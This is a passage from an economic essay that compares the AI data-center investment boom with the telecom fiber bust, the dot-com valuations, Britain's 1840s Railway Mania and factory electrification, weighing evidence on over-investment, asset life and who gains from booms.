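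*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) also questions whether companies built too many networks. The United States had 19 national fiber networks by 2001, and almost all of their owners were in bankruptcy a year later. But more than half of the growth came from swaps and long leases of cables that another company had laid. Counting only the routes that each company owned, Hogendorn found competition equivalent to about eight equal firms. He concluded that the problem was too many sellers of the same cables, who drove prices down, rather than too many physical networks. Because he counted routes, his result cannot show whether companies put too much fiber into each one, and it does not reduce the losses of the lenders who financed the networks.

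Buyers of network capacity gained first. In 2003 the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond described the long-distance business as a buyer's market. Investors who arrived after the crash also did well. Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value by 2002, but a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million, and the company bought weaker rivals. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that Tyco had spent billions of dollars building. Carriers that emerged from bankruptcy had shed most of their debts, so they could charge less than rivals that had avoided bankruptcy and still make money. Within a few years, Google was buying unused fiber for its own network, and the cheap capacity helped make online video possible. The original shareholders and many of the lenders received almost none of these gains.

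### Whether the share prices were irrational

Internet companies as a group were losing money in early 2000, so investors could not judge their shares by comparing price with profit. In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, Ofek and Richardson instead generously assumed that each company already earned the profit margin of an established business in its field. For example, 50 online retailers had sales of $4.5 billion and a market value of $72.7 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary shops, they would have earned $85 million, so investors were paying 856 times those hypothetical earnings. The ratio for the whole sector was 605.

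They then asked how fast the companies had to grow to deserve this. If a company reinvests its profits at a return of $r^*$ for $T$ years while investors require $r$, and then sells at an ordinary ratio of price to earnings, today's ratio should be

$$\frac{P}{E} = \left(\frac{1+r^*}{1+r}\right)^{T} \times \left(\frac{P}{E}\right)_{\text{ordinary}}$$

With an ordinary ratio of 20 and ten years of rapid growth, the term in brackets must be 1.406, which means the entire sector would have had to earn 40.6% a year above what investors required. At a required return of 16%, profits would have had to grow 63% a year for ten years. Among all American companies between 1951 and 1998, only the fastest-growing 2% had reached 31%.

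The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi disagreed in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006). Their argument is that uncertainty about growth raises the value of a share, because very fast growth adds more to the value than equally slow growth takes away. Take a share that pays $1 next year, with investors requiring 10%. If the dividend will certainly grow 6% a year, the share is worth

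$$\frac{\$1}{0.10-0.06} = \$25$$

If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 9%, the average is still 6%, but the share is worth either $14 or $100, so a reasonable buyer would pay $57. If investors then learn that growth will be 3%, the price drops by 75%, close to the Nasdaq's fall, even though they acted reasonably.

Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the prices of March 2000 and found that amount plausible, because it would also produce swings in share prices about as large as those that occurred. Their *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) explains why prices might fall even when a technology succeeds. While few businesses use the technology, its failure would hurt few people, so investors accept a low return for the risk. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors cannot avoid the risk, so they demand a higher return and pay less for shares.

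Ofek and Richardson saw the same violent swings as a sign of mispricing, which they attributed to limits on selling. Investors who thought internet shares were overpriced could profit only by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. These shares were expensive to borrow, so optimists set the price. Employees and early investors might have been less optimistic, but lockup agreements made when a company went public usually barred them from selling for six months. In the spring of 2000, lockups ended on shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Internet shares fell as much as 33% relative to the index in the six months after a lockup expired.

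The mechanism is disputed. *Options and the Bubble* (Battalio and Schultz, 2006) examined options trades minute by minute and found no evidence that limits on short selling had held prices up, since pessimists could cheaply bet against the shares with options. Still, some prices are hard to reconcile with any theory of rational buyers. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of Palm, which made handheld computers, and promised the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95, so each 3Com share carried a claim to about $142 of Palm stock, yet 3Com closed at $82. Uncertainty about Palm's growth cannot explain this, because it affects both prices equally.

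The two sides partly answer different questions. Pástor and Veronesi show that a rational investor could have paid the high prices, while Ofek and Richardson show that the actual buyers probably were not rational, at least in the extreme cases.

### AI point by point

The next table uses the figures for AI from the earlier sections.

| | Late 1990s | AI in 2026 | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
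| Use of capacity | 2.7% of installed fiber in use after the crash | Chips from 2020 still rent for about three times their running cost | The spending is sound |
| Customers' ability to pay | Many new carriers depended on investors and suppliers' loans | Customers cover most of Anthropic's computing, but investors fund over half of OpenAI's spending | Divided |
| Builders' profits | Almost all owners of national networks bankrupt by 2002 | Alphabet alone earned $26.2 billion in a quarter | The spending is sound |
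| Debt | Over $1 trillion worldwide, much of it owed by companies with little other income | Small next to Meta's value, but up to 90% of the cost of some developers' projects | Sound for hyperscalers, over-investment for developers |
| Share valuations | 605 times hypothetical earnings for internet companies | About 32 times earnings for Alphabet, 100 times hypothetical earnings for Anthropic | Sound for hyperscalers, doubtful for labs |
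| Asset life | Decades for fiber | About five or six years for chips | Over-investment |

Four of the six rows favor the hyperscalers, but the rows should not count equally. The full use of today's machines is good evidence that past spending was justified, but weaker evidence that the much larger capacity now under construction will be needed. UUNet also struggled to keep up with orders in the late 1990s, while other companies were laying the fiber that would ruin the market.

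A better comparison is between the growth builders need and the growth they can observe. Telecom companies acted on a forecast that traffic would grow 25,000-fold in four years, but it grew about 16-fold. The six companies in the AI estimates need revenue to grow roughly fourfold by 2028 to justify their capex through 2027, and AI revenue has recently grown faster than that. Bain's end-of-decade target of $6 trillion a year also passes the kind of check that Odlyzko applied to traffic, though less comfortably. It would equal about 12% of everything the world's workers earn, which is a lot to spend on AI but is physically possible, unlike streaming video through a telephone modem.

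The telecom mistake came from extrapolating a short period of extraordinary growth, and AI companies could repeat it. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in one quarter of 2026 and 47% in the next. A company that planned its 2029 capacity from the earlier figure would make the same error telecom companies made in 1997. Odlyzko observed that if the internet really grew 16-fold a year, the first company to arrive might gain an unbeatable lead, so no price for being first would be too high. Zuckerberg makes much the same argument for building early to reach superintelligence.

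Circular finance looks less threatening than it did in 1999. Amazon and Google have mostly bought shares in their AI customers instead of lending to them, so they have no fixed repayments to lose. Anthropic's operations now bring in more cash than they use, which was seldom true of Lucent's customers and is not yet true of OpenAI. But if a lab failed, a supplier's shares in it would be worth no more than Lucent's loans to Winstar.

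The valuation row for labs assumes a profit margin of 26%. At that margin, Ofek and Richardson's formula implies that Anthropic would need to earn about 17% a year above its investors' required return for ten years, compared with 40.6% for the internet sector of 2000. Their other finding may matter sooner, because the public owns only a small part of Anthropic and the price could move sharply when employees and earlier investors become free to sell. Investors in the strongest supplier also have a warning in Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that ran the internet. Its profits grew enormously after 2000, but its shares had cost about 200 times its yearly earnings, and they did not return to their peak until December 2025.

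AI investment is also larger relative to the economy than telecom investment was. Wachter and Wachter put telecom investment at about 1.5% of American GDP at its peak, and five companies' capex at 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The AI figures include some spending abroad and on things like warehouses, so they somewhat overstate the gap. Even so, the same percentage fall in spending would do more damage to the companies that supply the builders.

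The short life of chips is the strongest point against the AI companies. Suppose demand arrives three years late and the equipment earns nothing until then. With a 10% cost of capital, $100 of fiber meant to earn back its cost over 25 years loses about $27 of its value. The same $100 spent on chips that last five years loses about $66. On the mix of chips and buildings that Goldman Sachs expects for 2026 and 2027, the loss is about $55. Telecom companies could have survived a delay if they had borrowed less, because their cable would have been nearly as good when customers came, while chips will have lost most of their value by then.

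Chips' short lives would also end any glut sooner. Unused fiber held down prices for years, and new owners kept bankrupt networks running because the cables had no other use. If AI companies stopped buying chips, the stock would shrink quickly as owners retired the old ones, and chip rents could recover within a few years. The buildings and power connections would remain, and a later buyer could get them cheaply, as VSNL did with Tyco's cables.

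## Railways, electricity and the general pattern of technology booms

According to an old argument, investors in a boom may lose their money, but the public keeps what they built. The usual example is the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, and a more recent one is the cheap fiber that outlived the telecom crash. Electricity raises a different problem for AI investors, because American factories took about thirty years to adopt it, several times as long as an AI chip lasts.

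### The Railway Mania in numbers

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Companies needed Parliament's approval to build more, because it gave them the power to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Individual investors put up nearly all the money. The table uses figures from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Odlyzko, the mathematician who had measured internet traffic during the telecom boom.

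| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Railway revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 | £4.5 million |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7 million |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £15.0 million |

Railway investors hoped for dividends of 10% a year, which a few established lines paid, at a time when government bonds yielded about 3%. Odlyzko estimates that the spending plans then under discussion implied total investment of about £400 million by the end of 1850. A 10% return on that would require £40 million a year in profit, or about £67 million in revenue if running costs took 40% of revenue, as companies expected. Odlyzko estimates that investors implicitly expected revenue of £60 million, which was ten times the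 railways' revenue in 1845 and as much as the government collected in taxes. The railways' actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

The official forecasts were more modest but still too high. For the lines that Parliament approved in 1845, they projected yearly revenue of £11.40 for every £100 of capital, with 39% of it going to running costs, leaving investors a return of about 7%. Construction ended up costing about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower than forecast, and running costs took half of it. On those figures, track budgeted at £100 cost £150 and earned about £3.70 a year after running costs, a return of 2.5%.

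Dividends ended up close to that. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that established railways paid an average of 4.4% at the start of 1843, 7.3% in July 1847 and 2.9% at the end of 1850. Share prices had started to fall much earlier, dropping 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

The average combines old and new lines, which had very different returns. A shareholders' committee at the York and North Midland Railway found that lines authorized before 1845 were earning 7.65%, while those authorized in 1845 earned 4.15% and those authorized in 1846 earned 0.07%. The company had built its best routes first. Goldman Sachs's analysts think investors now largely accept that the AI capex of 2023 to 2025 is paying off, but for the railways, good returns on early lines were a poor guide to returns on later ones.

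Railway companies kept building long after share prices fell, because a half-finished line earned nothing. They also committed investors in advance by selling shares for a small deposit, with the rest owed in later installments (Campbell, 2013, *Deriving the railway mania*). If an investor paid £2 toward a £20 share and the line's value rose by 10%, the £2 stake doubled, which made speculation attractive. But the investor still owed £18, and when companies demanded the money, many shareholders had to sell. AI labs similarly use compute commitments to reserve capacity now and find most of the money later.

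### Whether the investors were irrational

Odlyzko blames a "collective hallucination" for the British railway mania. He argues that by August 1846 anyone could have added up the lines in service, under construction and newly approved, and seen that the industry's capital would exceed £200 million. A 10% return on even that amount required about £36 million of revenue, six times what the railways had earned in 1845. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published the key observation in a widely read survey in October 1846, but investors kept building.

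Campbell disagrees, at least about established railways. He compared their shares with those of 22 large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. Judged only by current dividends, railways were overpriced in 80 of those weeks. The overpricing disappeared once he allowed for the dividend growth the companies achieved over the following two years, but returned in 41 weeks when he allowed for six years of growth. He concludes that investors forecast the near future well but not the years beyond it, and acted rationally on what they expected.

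This defense is weaker than it sounds. If a share pays a steady dividend and investors require a 5% return, the first two years of dividends make up only about 9% of its value. Campbell is right that few people could have predicted the potato blight or the severity of the financial crisis of 1847. But he also says the expansion of the network was a lasting cause of the lower dividends, and investors could see that more lines were planned because Parliament published the mileage it had approved. The two authors agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether investors who ignore the long run are rational.

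Experienced businessmen investing their own money provided much of the capital for the Railway Mania, so inexperience does not explain the mistake. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examines the lists of people who subscribed to new lines. Merchants provided 30.7% of the capital and directors of established railways 15.3%, while women and clergymen, the supposedly naive investors, provided 1.2%. The lists leave out people who bought shares on the market afterwards. Members of the committees that promoted new lines made no larger first-day gains than other investors, and tended to choose lines that did worse later. Wachter and Wachter's method of inferring AI's future from hyperscalers' capex assumes that experienced businesspeople with their own money at stake judge well.

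Accounting fraud did not cause the railways' poor returns either, though it hid them for a while, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, paid dividends out of new investors' money, and the public blamed him for the collapse.

Past success played a larger part. Britain had already had a railway boom in the 1830s, which Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes as wildly speculative but profitable. Relative to GDP, it was comparable to about $2 trillion of investment in the United States. Its shares collapsed in 1837, but the lines opened, traffic matched the forecasts, and investors who kept their shares did well. Because the skeptics had been wrong once, they were easier to ignore in 1845. Both booms were speculative, but in the 1840s the industry needed far more revenue than the country was likely to provide.

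The railway enthusiasts were right about the eventual size of the industry. They imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but Britain only reached roughly 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Railway revenue reached 6% of GDP in 1905, sixty years after the Mania began. For comparison, Bain's target of $6 trillion a year for AI by 2031 is about 5% of today's world output.

### Why factories took thirty years to use electricity

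In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a web summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) calculates from industrial records that they supplied 78% by 1929.

Before electricity, one large steam engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* divides the change into three stages:

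1. Factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This sometimes saved energy, but the work went on as before.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Workers could then stop one group without stopping the others.
3. They put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Machines could now stand in the order in which the work passed between them.

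Most of the gain came with the third stage, which required a different kind of factory. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that buildings could be lighter and airier once they no longer had to support heavy shafts. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output rose 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours of work fell 5% and capital rose only 8%. Output per hour grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

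Owners were slow to rebuild their factories. The newsletter Faster, Please! quotes David's explanation that replacing plants that still worked did not pay. Suppose an old factory costs $80 a year to run, and a new electric one costs $65 a year to run plus $20 a year for its construction. The old factory is already paid for, so keeping it is $5 a year cheaper. The owner will switch when the old building needs replacing or when electricity cuts running costs by more than $20 a year.

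The history of electrification helps AI companies answer critics who point to weak productivity data. Electric motors supplied most of the power in factories by 1920, before most of the productivity gain arrived, so suppliers can sell a great deal of a technology before their customers' productivity improves.

Electricity is a less encouraging precedent for speed. Devine's figures imply that the capacity of factory motors grew roughly 70-fold in thirty years, or about 15% a year. If AI revenue grew at that pace, the six companies in the earlier estimates would take almost ten years to go from $180 billion a year to the $690 billion they need, and most of today's chips would be out of use by then. But office workers don't need a new building to use a chatbot, and the AI labs' revenue has been growing far faster than 15% a year. The electric precedent is more useful for estimating when AI will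 transform whole businesses than how soon they will start paying for it.

### How large the booms were

Claims that AI is the biggest investment boom in history often compare peaks with averages. The historical American figures below are averages from the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, and the British figure comes from Odlyzko's data. The last column is the sum of the yearly shares.

| Boom | Period | Average share of GDP per year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
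|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–50 | 4.0% | 28% |
| American railroads | 1865–90 | 2.4% | 62% |
| American electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1% | 23% |
| American interstate highways | 1956–73 | 1.6% | 29% |
| American telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% |
| American AI, as planned in September 2026 | 2025–32 | 3.6% | 29% |

The 3.6% is an average of planned spending over eight years. A chart in Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) labels it a peak, and gives peaks of 2.2% for railroads, 1.1% for telecom and 0.5% for electrification. If the March figures are right, those labels must be wrong, because a boom's peak cannot be lower than its average. 许's account of Van Nieuwerburgh's podcast describes 3.6% as a yearly average, 1.6 times the railroad era's and three times the internet era's. That implies averages of about 2.2% for railroads and 1.2% for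 telecom, so the chart probably shows revised averages mislabelled as peaks. Columbia Business School made a similar mistake when it compared the earlier 2.8% estimate for AI with the railroad boom "at its peak".

Actual spending is still smaller than the plans. The research firm TS Lombard expects AI and data centers to take about 2% of American GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*), which is below the railroads' average over a quarter of a century. Parekh also reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates only about 35% of the planned American data centers are credible. If companies carried out 35% of the plans in Van Nieuwerburgh's total, spending would average about 1.3% of GDP. The AI boom would then be close to electrification in size and far smaller than the British Railway Mania, whether measured by the Mania's peak year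 or its average.

### Installation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez fits such booms into a repeating pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including steam and railways, then steel and electricity, and most recently computing and telecommunications. Each takes around half a century and passes through the same phases:

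1. **Installation.** Investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure, well ahead of earnings, and speculation takes over.
2. **Crash.** Share prices collapse, a recession often follows, and governments change the rules.
3. **Deployment.** With the infrastructure in place, businesses and households learn to use the technology, and growth spreads through the economy.

The Railway Mania fits Perez's pattern well. The crash came in the late 1840s, and around 1850 Britain began 25 years of rapid growth. But Britain also had a railway boom in the 1830s, whose investors made money, and another in the 1860s, when deployment should have been steady. Electricity fits less well, because the great rise in factory productivity came before the crash of 1929. Perez can accommodate this by assigning that crash to the next revolution, that of oil and cars, but such flexibility makes the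 pattern hard to use for forecasting. Perez has described AI as part of the computing revolution, which had its crash in 2000. If AI is instead a revolution of its own, the pattern implies that its crash is still to come.

Her method also starts with technologies that changed the world and examines how people financed them, so it leaves out technologies that attracted a boom and then came to nothing. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch avoid this problem in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) by comparing dozens of technologies over about 150 years, including many that never had a bubble. They find that bubbles are more likely when four conditions hold: nobody knows how the technology will make money, investors can buy shares in companies devoted to it, inexperienced investors enter the market, and the technology makes a good story.

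AI clearly meets the first and last conditions, and Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 helped meet the second. The third is harder to establish, but Campbell and Turner's evidence suggests that it isn't essential, since novices provided little of the capital for new railways. On Goldfarb and Kirsch's account, the risk of a crash depends on market conditions, and an important technology need not go through one.

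### Whether bubbles pay for useful things

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, distinguishes financial bubbles from "industrial" ones, which leave useful inventions and equipment behind. Harford (2025) argues in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that because innovators keep so little of the value they create, as Nordhaus found, investors who judged their prospects soberly would build too little, and a mania makes up the shortfall.

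Countries can build lasting infrastructure without a bubble. The American government built the interstate highways at 1.6% of GDP a year, twice the average share that telecom took, without a speculative boom. Many continental European countries planned their railways centrally. Bubbles also don't always leave lasting infrastructure behind. Around 2000, European telecom companies paid roughly $100 billion for radio spectrum licenses. The spectrum already existed, so the payments mostly moved money from shareholders to governments.

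Historians disagree about how well money was spent in the British railway bubble. William Quinn, who has written a history of financial bubbles, told Harford that it left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the process was wasteful but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because the planners would have shared the same mistaken ideas about traffic.

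The three groups that a boom affects fared very differently:

- **Builders.** An investor who held established British railways from 1843 to 1850 and collected every dividend gained about 7% in total, compared with 57% on shares in other industries. Holders of the railways' bonds did well, as did shareholders of small lines that larger companies had leased or bought at high prices. Most of the people who lost money on the Great Western Railway had bought their shares after early 1845.
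- **Later owners.** Railway shares never fell as low again in that century as they did in late 1849, so buyers at the bottom did better. Between 1850 and 1860, the industry's revenue more than doubled while its invested capital grew by 42%.
- **The public.** Passengers and businesses had three and a half times as much railway in 1852 as in 1843. Coal, which used to double in price within a dozen miles of the mine, became much cheaper to move. The public also bore some of the cost, because contemporaries partly blamed railway spending for the financial crisis of 1847.

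*The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honor to the country but "commercially, they are great failures". Similarly, internet users and buyers of bankrupt networks gained more from the telecom boom than the original investors did.

AI would leave later owners with less than railways did. A railway that waited six years for traffic would still have had its route, bridges and tunnels, but most of the money spent on an AI campus goes to computing equipment that quickly loses its value. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If customers arrived six years late, the $68 of computing equipment in every $100 spent would be worth almost nothing. If the building and power equipment last 20 years, about $22 of the original $100 would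 remain for whoever buys the site.

By the same proportions, only about a third of the planned AI spending of 3.6% of GDP a year would go into infrastructure, meaning buildings and power. That is about 1.1% of GDP, the same as electrification and less than half the American railroads' share.

The boom would leave some things that outlast the chips, such as chip factories, better algorithms, open-weight models and engineers who know how to build them. Most of these benefits would go to the public rather than to the companies that paid for the data centers or anyone who later bought the buildings.
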